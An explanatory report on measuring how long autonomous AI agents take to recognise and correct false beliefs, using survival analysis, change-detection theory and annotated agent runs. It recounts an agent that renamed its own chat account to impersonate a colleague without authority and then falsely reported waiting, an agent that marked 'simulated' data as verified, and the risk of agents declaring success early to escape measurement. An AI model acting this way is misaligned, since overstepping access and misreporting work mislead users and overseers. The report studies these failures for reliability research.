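# Measuring how long autonomous agents take to notice and recover from false beliefs

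## Agents, false beliefs and the stages of correction

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task on its own by repeatedly choosing an action and reading the result, sometimes for hours. It can come to treat something false as true, for instance that a test passed or that a colleague has received a message. It may discover the mistake at the next step, a hundred steps later or never, and it keeps acting in the meantime. The time to correction runs from the step where the agent first states or acts on the false belief to the step where it has fixed the error and its effects.

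*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, set in an imaginary software firm with its own websites, file store and chat service. Language models play the agent's colleagues, including a software engineer named Alex Turner. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a wider study of failures, retells a run in which the agent had to ask Turner through the chat where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server.

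The agent had logged in to the chat as an administrator. Instead of looking Turner up in the directory, it opened the user administration page and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to a different colleague, addressed to Alex, and for the remaining 81 turns reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run lasted 22 minutes and 98 actions. At the end, the agent had copied nothing and its account still had the wrong name.

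The models that Xu and colleagues tested are weak by present standards. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3 percent of the 175 tasks. The run therefore doesn't show how often a current agent would do this, but it is useful because it is short enough to follow and most of it took place after the mistake.

### The loop and the harness

Every agent of this kind runs in a loop. At step t the model produces some reasoning rₜ, which the log may or may not include, and an action aₜ, such as a click or a command. The environment returns an observation oₜ, such as a screenshot or the output of a program. With o₀ for whatever the agent saw at the start, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, write the history up to step t as

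τₜ = (o₀, r₁, a₁, o₁, …, rₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

and the next action as a draw from the agent's policy π, given the goal g and that history:

aₜ₊₁ ~ π(· | g, τₜ)

One attempt at a task, from o₀ to the last observation, is a run. Papers also call it a trajectory or a trace.

The formula is a simplification, because a model can read only a limited amount of text and images at once. Its context is whatever it can read when it chooses its next action. The software around the model, called the harness, builds that context, supplies the tools and stores the notes. Xu and colleagues ran most of their experiments with a harness named OpenHands, which gives the model a command line, a Python session and a web browser, and at each step passes it the earlier history and the newest observation. With such a harness, every "still waiting" becomes part of the context for the model's next action.

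When a run outgrows the model's context, a harness may replace older material with a summary, a process called compaction. The summary may then be all that the model can read of those steps. Wang and colleagues warn that a summary can change a stored item from "not checked" to "verified" with nothing to mark the change. The full log and the model's context can therefore differ, and an observation that has dropped out of the context can no longer correct a false belief.

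The harness also affects how long an error lasts. In the Alex Turner run, it had no rule to stop the agent after repeated identical reports of waiting. Stopping the agent after ten such reports, for example, would have ended the run about seventy turns sooner, although it would not have shown the agent what was wrong. Time to correction is therefore a property of the model and harness together, and may well differ for the same model in another harness.

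### What counts as a belief

A false belief here is a wrong claim about the world or the task that an agent states or that its actions depend on. An observer can look for either in the log, so timing an agent's errors doesn't require deciding whether language models have beliefs in the full human sense.

In the Alex Turner run, the two go together. The agent said it was waiting for Alex's reply, and waiting makes sense only if Alex has the question. The renaming is harder to classify. Xu and colleagues describe a similar episode in which an agent that could not find the right person on the chat gave another user that person's name, and they treat it as a fake shortcut around the hard part of the task. (In their version the agent renames someone else's account, so it may be a different run.) If the renaming was a shortcut, the agent may have known whose account it was. The clear false belief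 is the later one, that Alex had received the question.

What an agent says can also differ from what it does. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for hallucination in agents, distinguishes the two when it scores cases where an action had no effect. The agent gets 2 points if it explicitly says that the action had no effect and adapts. It gets 1 if it takes corrective action but shows no reasoning about the failure, and 0 if it carries on as though the action had worked. An agent that scores 1 has stopped acting on the false belief without saying that it was false.

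An agent can also remark on a problem without acting on it. In one run that Wang and colleagues describe, a verifying agent noted that some gyms had "simulated" distances but still reported those gyms as verified. Someone who read only the agent's remarks might conclude that it had caught the problem. An agent may also state a belief that it does not hold, in the sense that it would have acted the same way without it. Researchers who measure correction times therefore have to specify whether the agent's words or its actions mark the start of the interval, and which mark the end.

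### Fault, error and failure

Engineers who build dependable computer systems distinguish between failures, errors and faults. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's total state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the known or presumed cause of an error. A fault does not always lead to a failure. For example, if a program overwrites a wrong value before anything needs it, no failure follows. An error that nothing has signalled is called a latent error.

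Wang and colleagues apply this scheme to agents. In the Alex Turner run, they identify the fault as the decision to rename an account rather than search the directory. This led to an error in the agent's understanding of the task, which included a question that Turner had supposedly received, and another on the chat server, which now listed an account under the wrong name. The failure that a user would notice is the missing repository.

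The renaming was itself an earlier failure. The task, as Wang and colleagues specify it, gave the agent no authority to write to the user directory, so the renaming broke that condition and would have done so even if the agent had then started the server without further trouble.

A false belief is thus one kind of error, a wrong item in the agent's picture of the world or the task. Studies of agents often count other kinds too. Duan and colleagues include incorrect tool calls and repeated actions that stall progress, some of which need not involve a wrong claim. Their error figures therefore cover more than false beliefs and do not directly measure how often false beliefs occur.

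### From onset to recovery

Four points in a run mark the course of a correction. Onset is the first step at which the agent states or acts on the false belief. The first contrary evidence is the first observation in the agent's context that contradicts the belief. Recognition is the first step at which the agent says it was wrong or acts to address the error. Recovery is the first step at which the agent has fixed both the error and its effects on the task.

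Duan and colleagues give a short example in which these points are close together. An agent was looking for a flight on Delta's website. At step 3 it selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, and at step 4 it typed "SEA" there. It noticed the problem at step 5 and reopened the Delta site at step 8 to resume the search. This run appears in the table beside the Alex Turner run.

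| Point | Flight search | Alex Turner run |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | Step 3, when the agent selects the wrong field | The message to the wrong colleague, roughly 17 actions in |
| First contrary evidence | By the result of step 4 at the latest | The earlier of two observations that displayed it |
| Recognition | Step 5 | None |
| Recovery | Step 8 | None before the run ended |

(The figure of 17 is simply 98 actions less 81 turns of waiting, on the assumption that each turn was one action.)

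The time to correction divides into three intervals. The first runs from the onset of the false belief until contrary evidence appears in the agent's context, and its length depends partly on the environment and partly on how often the agent checks. In the second, from that evidence to recognition, the agent has what it needs but fails to use it. In the third, from recognition to recovery, the agent repairs the damage, which takes longer the more it has built on the mistake. In the flight search, recognition came two steps after onset and recovery three steps after that, for a total of five.

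The Alex Turner run never got past the second interval. Wang and colleagues count two observations that displayed the contrary evidence, but they record no detection and no response. They do not tie the two observations to particular steps, so the length of the first interval is unknown. It could be zero, because evidence against a belief may already be in the context when the agent adopts it. The total duration of the error is also unknown, except that it was at least as long as the 81 turns of waiting. Statisticians call such a duration censored, because observation ended before the event had occurred.

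The remedy depends on which interval the delay falls in. An agent that lacks evidence needs to check the world more often. The agent in the chat had the evidence in front of it twice, and showing it a third time might have made no difference.

Recovery is the hardest of the four points to define. Suppose that after forty turns the agent had noticed its mistake, found the real Turner and got its answer. The false belief would be gone, but the chat server would still list an administrator's account under Turner's name. As Wang and colleagues note, restoring the agent's own state would not undo that. For each error, Duan and colleagues specify an observable state that shows the error, or the obstacle it created for the task, is gone. They also accept a valid alternative route as recovery. By that standard, the agent might well count as recovered once it had Turner's answer, but under the stricter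 definition above, which includes the effects, it would also have to change the name back.

### Recovery without recognition, and the reverse

Some errors go away without the agent ever identifying them. In the runs that Duan and colleagues examined, agents recovered unaided from 725 errors, and 172 of these (24 percent) had no observable point of recognition. In one example, a shopping agent has established that one product is over budget and that another meets every requirement, yet it keeps switching between the two pages and learns nothing new. It eventually picks the product that qualifies, which ends the loop, but it never mentions the loop or tries to stop it.

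The figure counts only observable recognition, and an agent may notice its mistake during reasoning that the log omits, so the true share of unrecognised recoveries may be lower. The shopping example also involves wasted effort more than false belief. A wrong claim that later steps depend on would probably disappear by itself less often, but the figure does not establish this.

Agents notice other errors but don't correct them. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues describe, agents typically responded to a flagged problem with a new plan that changed the next action but kept the belief behind it, so the same loop returned in a different form. Sometimes repair is impossible, as when the wrong person has already read a message. In all these cases, the time to recognition is known, but the time to correction is still increasing. A study that reported only the time to recognition would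 make the agents look better than they were.

### What a pass or fail score leaves out

Xu and colleagues score a run mainly by its results. Each task has checkpoints worth a certain number of points. The full completion score is 1 if the agent passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. A second score gives partial credit:

partial score = 0.5 × (points earned ÷ points available) + 0.5 × full completion score

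The Alex Turner run fails on the first measure. A run would also fail if the agent noticed its mistake after two turns, restored the account, wrote to the real Turner and then ran out of time while building the server. Partial credit might separate the two runs, but only by the milestones reached, and would not show when either agent understood that something was wrong. An agent could also rename the account, happen to find the repository some other way and score 1, unless someone had written a checkpoint for the user directory.

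An agent's step count alone does not show how long an error lasted, because a high count can also result from a hard task or a slow method. Xu and colleagues report that Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged about 40 steps per task, while the more successful Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged about 27. They examined the runs and found that the weaker model had sometimes got stuck in a loop or wandered aimlessly.

Duan and colleagues compared recovery with final results in 727 runs that contained at least one error. Agents completed the task in 60.0 percent of the runs in which they recovered from every annotated error, 18.0 percent of those in which they recovered from only some, and 20.6 percent of those in which they recovered from none. Full recovery is associated with success, although easier tasks may partly explain both. Final scores alone don't reliably show whether an agent recovered, because some agents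 failed after recovering from every annotated error and others passed without recovering from any.

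## Calculating the time to correction

Some of an agent's errors are still uncorrected when a run ends. Any measure of how quickly the agent corrects itself has to account for these errors, even though nobody knows how long they would have lasted.

### Why averaging only the corrected errors misleads

Suppose an observer tracks ten of an agent's false beliefs and counts the steps from the onset of each. The agent corrects five of them, after 2, 2, 3, 5 and 12 steps. The other five are still uncorrected when observation stops, at 4, 8, 20, 30 and 30 steps. These numbers are made up, but real data have the same form.

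The simplest summary uses only the five known times, which have a median of 3 steps and a mean of 4.8. This makes the agent look fast, because slow corrections rarely get into the average. If runs last 30 steps, the average can't include an error that would take 50 steps to correct. An agent that corrected only the two easiest errors would look even faster, with an average of 2 steps. Duan and colleagues report medians of two steps in one set of tasks and three in another, which also cover only the errors that agents corrected.

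Another shortcut is to treat each uncorrected error as though the agent had corrected it at the last observation. This gives a median of 6.5 and a mean of 11.6. Both are still too low, because the uncorrected beliefs probably lasted beyond the last observation.

*Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data* (Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz, 2024) measured the bias from dropping censored cases in a simulation of 1,000 cases, about 31 percent of them censored. The true median was 25. Dropping the censored cases gave an estimate of 22.1, while the Kaplan-Meier method, the standard remedy, gave 25.1.

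Choosing runs by their outcome can bias the figure the other way. Wang and colleagues studied failed runs and recorded the earliest fault that led to each failure. Such a sample excludes errors that an agent fixed completely, so it can't show how often or how quickly agents correct themselves.

### The survival curve

The Kaplan-Meier method dates from 1958. Medical researchers often use it to study how long patients live, which explains its vocabulary. Let T be the time to correction in steps. The survival function is the probability that a false belief is still uncorrected after t steps:

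S(t) = P(T > t)

In medicine a high curve is usually good news, but here it means that false beliefs last. The hazard is the chance that the agent corrects the belief at step t, given that it has not done so earlier:

h(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t)

A belief that is uncorrected after t steps has got through every step up to t, so

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

The method estimates the hazard h(t) as d/n, where n is the number of beliefs that are uncorrected and under observation just before step t, and d is the number that the agent corrects at that step. A censored belief counts in n until the observer stops following it. At steps with no correction, the hazard estimate is zero and the curve stays flat, so the curve in the example changes at only four steps.

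| Step | Under observation (n) | Corrected (d) | Share remaining | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 8/10 | 0.800 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 0.800 × 7/8 = 0.700 |
| 5 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 0.700 × 5/6 = 0.583 |
| 12 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.583 × 3/4 = 0.4375 |

After step 3, seven beliefs remain. Observation of one stops at step 4, leaving six at step 5, when the agent corrects one. Observation of another stops at step 8, leaving four at step 12. The curve stays at 0.4375 from step 12 until step 30.

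The median is the first step at which the curve is at or below one half. That is step 12, four times the median of the corrected errors. The mean is the area under the curve, here up to step 30:

(2 × 1) + (1 × 0.8) + (2 × 0.7) + (7 × 0.583) + (18 × 0.4375) ≈ 16.2 steps

Statisticians call this a restricted mean because it counts only the first 30 steps of each error. The curve never reaches zero, so these data aren't enough to calculate an unrestricted mean. Any report of the restricted mean also has to state the limit, since the same ten beliefs have a restricted mean of 11.8 steps if the limit is 20.

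Ten errors is a very small sample. The last fall in the curve depends on one correction among four beliefs, and without it the curve would stop at 0.583 and there would be no median. A larger sample doesn't guarantee a median either. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) reports 84,540 runs in which an agent could take a small reward at any of 20 steps or hold out for a larger one. About five in six held out to the end, so the survival curve stayed well above one half. The paper lists a median of 17 steps, but this can't be the Kaplan-Meier median. It also gives a restricted mean of 16.5 steps out of 20, which doesn't require the curve to reach one half.

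*A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* (Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2004) explains that the method also assumes censored errors had the same prospects of correction as those still under observation. A fixed step limit may satisfy this assumption if late errors are much like early ones, but a rule that stops stuck agents does not. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, ended a run if the agent made the same tool call with the same arguments three times within six steps. An agent in such a loop is probably less likely than others to correct itself soon, so treating its error like any other censored error would make the curve fall too fast.

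### What a falling hazard means

In the example, the agent made four corrections in the first five steps after onset. The ten beliefs were observed for a total of 41 steps in that period, so the hazard was about 10 percent per step. From step 6 to step 30, the agent made one correction in 75 observed steps, or about 1.3 percent per step. Five corrections are too few to establish a trend, but a large sample with this pattern would show a falling hazard.

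If the hazard stayed at 10 percent, the agent would be as likely to correct a 20-step-old error at the next step as a new one, and the expected wait for a correction would always be ten steps. When the hazard falls, the longer an error has lasted, the less reason a supervisor has to expect the agent to correct it at the next step.

One possible cause of a falling hazard is that beliefs become harder to correct with time, for instance because the agent writes them into its notes and builds on them. The other is a mixture of easy and hard errors. Suppose that half of all errors have a constant hazard of 50 percent per step and half a constant hazard of 2 percent. The overall hazard falls from 26 percent at the first step to about 2 percent by the tenth because almost all the easy errors have been corrected, even though no individual error has become harder to correct.

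The two causes call for different remedies. If beliefs harden, early intervention is valuable for nearly every error, but in a mixture the task is to identify the hard ones. The curve alone can't separate them. Comparing errors of the same kind helps, and the regression that Bogdanov and colleagues used is one way to do it:

log(h / (1 − h)) = αₜ + Xβ

Here αₜ is a separate baseline for each step, X describes the conditions, such as the model and the kind of error, and β measures how much each condition shifts the hazard. If the baseline still falls after X accounts for the kind of error, hardening becomes more plausible. However, unrecorded differences between errors could also cause the decline.

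### When the agent declares success

Some errors remain uncorrected because the agent declares the task complete and stops. Statisticians call this a competing event, or competing risk, because it rules out the event they are studying, which here is the correction. The false belief then passes to whoever receives the result. A run that reaches its step limit is different because the agent might have corrected the belief if it had been allowed to continue.

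Suppose observation of the two beliefs ended at steps 4 and 8 because the agent declared success, while the other three uncorrected beliefs reached a limit. By step 12 the agent has corrected five of the ten beliefs, or 50 percent. The Kaplan-Meier curve gives 1 − 0.4375, or about 56 percent, because it treats the two beliefs that ended in declared success as if the agent could still correct them at the same rate as the rest.

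The right quantity is the cumulative incidence, the share of errors that the agent has actually corrected by step t:

F(t) = sum over steps s ≤ t of U(s − 1) × d/n

U(s − 1) is the share of errors for which the agent has neither made a correction nor declared success by the end of the previous step. At step 12 it is 0.4, so one correction among four beliefs adds 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.1, bringing the total to 0.5. The average time without a correction, again up to 30 steps, rises from 16.2 to 17.4 steps.

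The difference can be much larger. Alligon and colleagues cite a study of relapse after stem-cell transplants in which the estimated five-year probability of relapse was 0.515 when deaths were treated as censored and 0.316 when death was treated as a competing event. For agents, the mistaken use of censoring would also reward bad behaviour, since an agent that declared success soon after each difficult error would remove those errors from the calculation.

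*Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* describes the Kaplan-Meier figure as the probability in an ideal world where the other events do not exist. A developer might want this figure to know how fast an agent would correct its errors if it could not stop early, but it doesn't describe the corrections users actually get.

Crashes can be hard to classify. In 26 of 58 runs from one set that Wang and colleagues scanned, a content filter at the model's provider stopped the coordinating agent, and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Such a crash might count as censoring in a study of the model's own behaviour if it was unrelated to the error. But the user has already received an answer, so from their point of view the run has ended.

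### Steps, tokens, clock time and external actions

These calculations work in any unit, but the choice of unit affects which errors look serious. The number of steps shows how many chances the agent had to notice the error. Tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, measure cost and how much of the context the error may fill. Clock time matters when other people or processes act on the error before it is corrected. External actions, such as messages to people or changes to shared systems, are a rough measure of what the agent may be unable to undo.

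In the Alex Turner run, the agent falsely believed for at least 81 steps that Turner had received its question. That was about 18 minutes if the actions were evenly spaced. Wang and colleagues count only two external changes in the whole run, the renamed account and the message to the wrong colleague. The false belief began with that message, and the agent made no further external changes while it waited, so the episode's length measured in external changes is zero.

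An agent can also notice a false belief within a few steps but too late to prevent harm. Suppose an agent wrongly believes a mailing script is in test mode. It runs the script, reads the delivery report and sees its mistake one step later, but 3,000 customers already have the message.

Steps also vary in size. Khanal and colleagues found that document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for programming tasks that take a person just as long. A harness that lets the model bundle several commands into one step would shorten every correction time measured in steps without making the agent notice errors sooner. Steps are still the most convenient unit for comparing agents in the same harness, provided that the number of external actions before correction is reported too.

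### Delay against false alarms

An agent could reduce its time to recognition by doubting everything, but it would also reject true beliefs. The theory of quickest change detection, which developed around industrial quality control, deals with the same tradeoff. An observer receives a stream of measurements whose distribution changes at an unknown moment, and has to raise an alarm soon after the change but rarely before it. For an agent, the change is the onset of a false belief, the alarm is recognition, and a false alarm is the rejection of something true.

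The statistician E. S. Page proposed a procedure called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. Let f₀ be the distribution of observations when all is well and f₁ the distribution after the change. The procedure keeps a running score

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + log(f₁(Xₙ) / f₀(Xₙ)))

and raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold b. An observation that is more probable after the change raises the score, and one that is more probable before it lowers the score. Because the score can't fall below zero, a long trouble-free period doesn't delay a later alarm.

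*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the trade-off between fast detection and false alarms with a small shift that begins at observation 500. With a threshold of 2, the alarm comes 60 observations after the shift. Lowering the threshold to 1 would detect the shift sooner but cause a false alarm at observation 112.

In 1971 Gary Lorden defined the best procedure as the one with the smallest worst-case average delay for a given limit on false alarms. He showed that Page's procedure approaches this optimum as false alarms become rare. If α is the permitted number of false alarms per observation, the shortest achievable delay is roughly

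delay ≈ |log α| / D

where D is the average value of log(f₁/f₀) after the change, in other words the evidence that each new observation supplies. If D is 0.5, allowing one false alarm per 100 steps means a delay of about 9 steps. One per 1,000 steps means about 14. If the evidence is ten times weaker, the first figure rises to about 92. Fewer false alarms therefore cost relatively little time, while weak evidence costs a great deal.

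These figures are only a guide for agents, because the basic theory assumes independent observations that arrive whatever the observer does, while an agent chooses where to look. One visit to the staff directory could have supplied more evidence about Alex Turner than 81 turns of waiting. Checking can raise D and so shorten the delay without making the agent more suspicious in general.

*Minimum Delay Object Detection From Video* (2019) points out that, with no limit on false alarms, the best rule is to declare a detection at the first frame. Similarly, an agent that announced after every step that it was mistaken and started again would recognise each error almost immediately but never finish a task. It would also create new errors whenever it replaced a true belief with a false one. Correction time should therefore be reported with a second figure, such as how many true beliefs the agent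 abandons per 100 steps.

Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, applied the theory to unsupported passages in generated text. At an average of one false alarm per 100 tokens of supported text, a detector that accumulated evidence raised the alarm after 11.5 tokens but caught only 24 percent of the onsets. A detector that judged each token separately took 17.9 tokens but caught 40 percent, so ranking the two by speed alone would hide the slower one's higher detection rate. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay lasting until the end of the text, the average delays were between 56 and 66 tokens. These averages are minimums, for the same reason as the mean of 11.6 in the ten-belief example.

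Accumulating evidence also takes time, and a run may end first. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) compared a monitor that adds up evidence across steps with one that evaluates each step separately. The accumulating monitor's detection rate was 40 percentage points higher when nine or more steps followed the onset of a failure, but only 9 points higher when three or fewer did. In a collection of runs from another project, 61 percent of failures ended within three steps of onset.

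Dubey's results also show that a threshold set for one agent may not work for another. A monitor calibrated on one model raised false alarms on 75 percent of healthy runs by a different model, so anyone comparing two agents has to measure false alarms separately for each.

### Related measures

Engineers who run computer services have long used similar averages. Mean time to detect is usually the time from the start of a fault until a person or monitoring tool notices it, which corresponds to the interval from onset to recognition. Mean time to repair, or to recovery, is the time taken to restore service. Some teams measure it from the failure and others from its detection, so two figures with the same name may not be comparable.

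*MTTR-A* (Or, 2025) adapts mean time to recovery to groups of agents and divides it into the time to detect a fault, decide on a response and carry it out. However, its formal definition measures from the moment the system detects the fault and averages only over faults that end in recovery, so it would leave out an agent that waited 81 turns without noticing anything.

Or's test also shows why recovery time needs to be read with the frequency of faults. Simulated delays produced a median recovery time of 6.21 seconds, and the time between faults was 6.73 seconds. Or concludes that recovery took up about 8 percent of the running time, but the paper's formula for uptime gives 6.73 / (6.73 + 6.21), or 52 percent, which means the system would have spent nearly half its time recovering.

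The Meltdown Onset Point of Khanal and colleagues is a measure of a different kind. It looks for the moment when an agent's work becomes disorganised, using the variety of tools in its last five calls. If pᵢ is the share of those calls that went to tool i, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The onset point is the first step at which H exceeds 1.711 bits and is higher than it was five steps earlier. If no step qualifies, the onset point is infinite. With a window of five calls, exceeding the threshold means the agent used at least four different tools. On the longest tasks, DeepSeek V3 crossed the threshold in 19 percent of runs, typically at step 17, and MiniMax M2.5 in 13 percent, typically at step 24. These two models also had the best partial-credit scores on those tasks, while most of the weaker models never crossed the threshold. Khanal and colleagues attribute this pattern to the stronger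 models' more ambitious strategies, but a model that is making good progress may also use four tools in five calls.

The measure records how far into a run a collapse starts. It doesn't record when the collapse ends, so an agent that recovers after two steps can have the same value as one that never recovers. It can also miss a false belief that leads to orderly behaviour. If an agent sends a message to the wrong person and keeps calling the same tool while it waits for a reply, its entropy is zero however long it waits.

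## Correction times in ordinary agent runs

Most evidence about correction times comes from ordinary runs, in which agents made their own mistakes and researchers planted none. Three teams published annotations of such runs between September and November 2026, and their results seem to disagree. Duan and colleagues found that agents corrected about half of their errors, usually within a few steps. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that agents recovered from a first mistake in fewer than a third of runs. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, no agent completely repaired the error that caused the failure.

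### What the teams annotated

Duan and colleagues collected 1,403 errors from 1,259 runs in a dataset called ReInBench. In 986 of the runs, agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Kimi K2.5 operated desktop programs and browsers with mouse and keyboard. In the other 273, an agent built on GPT-5 worked on websites. Two language models marked the errors independently. Three researchers then checked every annotation and, where the models had disagreed, reviewed the whole run again together. An error counts as recovered even if the task later fails. If the same error returns, it counts as a new one. This rule produces more recoveries and shorter recovery times than treating the whole episode as one long error.

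Rahman and colleagues examined 2,518 runs and released 1,423 of them as a benchmark called TRAVERSE. Agents worked in a command-line terminal in 1,851 of the runs examined, repaired software in 565 and analysed biological data in 102. They call the terminal tasks "computer use", a term that more often refers to using graphical programs like those in ReInBench. Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. Rahman and colleagues define a mistake as a decision that changes something, is wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time, and leads away from any path that could still solve the task. The agent recovers if it solves the task anyway.

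Wang and colleagues, at Villanova University, studied 95 failed runs by teams of agents, most of which were answering research questions. They used a language model, Claude, to read each run in full and record the earliest fault that led to the failure. They don't yet have figures on how often human annotators would agree with it. People had already marked a decisive step in 88 of the runs, and Claude's choice was within one step of theirs in 59 percent of those. The two steps don't have to match, because people had marked the step whose correction would have saved the run, which can come after the first fault.

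### How many errors agents corrected, and how fast

In ReInBench, agents corrected 659 of 1,202 errors in desktop tasks (54.8 percent) and 66 of 201 in web tasks (32.8 percent). Corrections took a median of two steps in desktop tasks, with a maximum of 78, and a median of three steps in web tasks, with a maximum of 48.

These times understate the delay because they cover only corrected errors. The published shares give a rough idea of how much, if errors that outlast their run count as never corrected. Agents corrected 54.8 percent of desktop errors, so half of all desktop errors are corrected only after about 91 percent of the eventual corrections have happened (0.5 / 0.548). The median for all desktop errors therefore lies among the slowest tenth of corrections rather than at two steps. Web tasks have no median because agents corrected only a third of the errors.

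When agents corrected an error, they typically recognised it about one step after onset, but the time they took to repair it varied more. In desktop tasks, 73.3 percent of the errors that agents visibly recognised and later fixed were gone within two steps of recognition. Most of the long delays in correcting errors therefore came after recognition. This doesn't show that recognition is easy, because the comparison excludes errors that agents never noticed.

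The models differed in how often they corrected errors but hardly in how quickly, with a median correction time of two steps for each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 65.9 percent of its desktop errors, Kimi K2.5 60.9 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 45.6 percent. On tasks where all three made errors, the figures were 64.4, 52.7 and 43.8 percent. Comparing only the median times would therefore miss the 20-point gap between the two Claude models.

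The correction rate can also mislead without the number of errors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet left an average of about 1.05 errors uncorrected per run, compared with 0.35 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.31 for Kimi K2.5. Kimi corrected a smaller share of its errors than Sonnet 4.5 but left slightly fewer uncorrected because it made fewer.

Errors in the failed runs lasted much longer. Wang and colleagues found that the fault that caused a failure typically occurred 18 percent of the way through a run. The run then continued for a median of 5.5 steps, with a mean of 17.9 and a maximum of 126, before it produced the failing output or ended. No agent had fully repaired the fault by then, so these are minimum durations.

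Results for coding agents were similar. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, studied 1,794 terminal runs. A language model drafted the annotations, and two people decided every label. In 71 percent of the successful runs, the agent had recovered from at least one error. Successful recoveries took a median of five steps, compared with twelve for failed attempts. Zhao and colleagues suggest that agents cap repair attempts that run longer than successful ones usually do, but the data don't establish where the cap should be. A five-step limit, for example, could cut off nearly half of the repairs that worked.

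### How one error affects the next

Duan and colleagues also asked whether an agent that has corrected one error does better on the next. They paired each corrected error with every later error in the same run, which gave 613 pairs. Agents corrected the later error in 76.0 percent of pairs when the two errors were of the same type, such as typing into the wrong field twice, and in 47.5 percent when the types differed. When they corrected the later error, the correction took no more steps than the earlier one in 79.4 percent of same-type pairs and 52.5 percent of different-type pairs.

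Agents may have learned something reusable from the first correction. But some kinds of error are easier to correct, and an agent that has corrected one has shown that it can handle that kind. Because a returning error counts as new, an agent that keeps making the same easily fixed mistake also adds many favourable pairs. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare agents that meet the same error with and without the earlier experience.

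Rahman and colleagues measured the opposite effect, how much one wrong step raises the chance of another. In software repair, 3.0 percent of steps were wrong after a correct step and 40.4 percent after a wrong one. In terminal tasks, the figures were 5.3 and 58.1 percent. A step was therefore about 13.5 times as likely to be wrong after a wrong step in software repair, and about 11 times as likely in terminal tasks.

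If those chances stayed constant, a streak of wrong steps would last on average 1 / (1 − 0.404), or about 1.7 steps, in software repair and 2.4 in terminal tasks. These averages don't measure correction times, because an agent can take a sensible step, such as saving a file, while an earlier error is still in place. About 84 percent of the failed runs in these two domains ended on a step marked as correct.

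Some of the clustering may reflect a mix of hard tasks, with many wrong steps, and easy ones, with few. A second analysis suggests that earlier mistakes also lead to later ones. A language model sorted the mistakes into new ones and consequences of earlier ones, and the share of new mistakes fell from 58 percent in the first third of a run to 39 percent in the last third.

The same sorting indicates where false beliefs tend to sit. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands, made up 45 percent of all mistakes, but only 35 percent of them were fresh. Mistakes of reasoning, which include false assumptions and misdiagnosed causes, were much rarer at 11 percent, and 69 percent of them were fresh. A failed command in the log is thus often a sign of a wrong belief some steps earlier. (The two models that did the sorting agreed only moderately on which mistakes were fresh, so the exact shares are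 uncertain.)

### Why noticing an error may not help

Agents failed to solve the task after their first mistake in 69.5 percent of the runs that Rahman and colleagues could assess, and in 38.5 percent they never acknowledged having gone wrong. When they did acknowledge it, an error message had usually prompted them. When nothing had visibly failed, they caught the mistake in about one run in seven.

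Agents repairing software overlooked the first mistake in 76 percent of cases but still solved the task in 72 percent. Terminal agents usually noticed that something was wrong, yet solved only 19 percent of the tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. A coding agent that changes the wrong function can run the tests, see one fail, and edit the code again until they pass. It may never mention that its first idea was wrong. A terminal agent often has no such test, so even when it suspects a mistake, it can't easily tell whether a repair has worked.

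Within each domain, agents that noticed the mistake recovered about as often as those that didn't (18 versus 16 percent in terminal tasks). Pooling the domains makes noticing look harmful, an example of Simpson's paradox, because agents noticed mistakes most often in the tasks where recovery was rarest.

These results depend on what counts as noticing. Rahman and colleagues used a language model to look for an acknowledgement in the agent's reasoning, whereas this report's definition of recognition also includes action aimed at the error. A coding agent that edits its code after a failed test would meet this report's definition but perhaps not theirs. Rahman and colleagues call their findings on recovery and on differences between domains directional because they come from smaller samples than the rest of the study.

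Results from Zhao and colleagues also suggest that a lack of feedback is only part of the explanation. All their runs were terminal tasks, and visible error signals appeared about as often in successful runs (74 percent) as in failed ones (72 percent). But the agent responded to at least one signal before the error became unrecoverable in 92 percent of the successful runs, compared with 37 percent of the failed ones. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the failed runs, because the median time between the decisive error and the point where it became unrecoverable was one step, which left little opportunity to respond.

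An agent can also notice a problem and misjudge its cause. Zhao and colleagues found that in 24 percent of the failed runs, the agent spent most of its remaining steps repairing the wrong thing, for a median of 21 steps. Its second false belief, about the cause, left the first error uncorrected.

In other runs, the contrary evidence arrives late. In one terminal run, an agent built on GPT-5 tried to change into a code repository at step 2. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had succeeded. It then built a website in the wrong directory. No error message showed that there was no repository there until step 23. Most of the delay fell between onset and this first contrary evidence, and the agent would have shortened it by printing the current directory, but not by paying closer attention to error messages.

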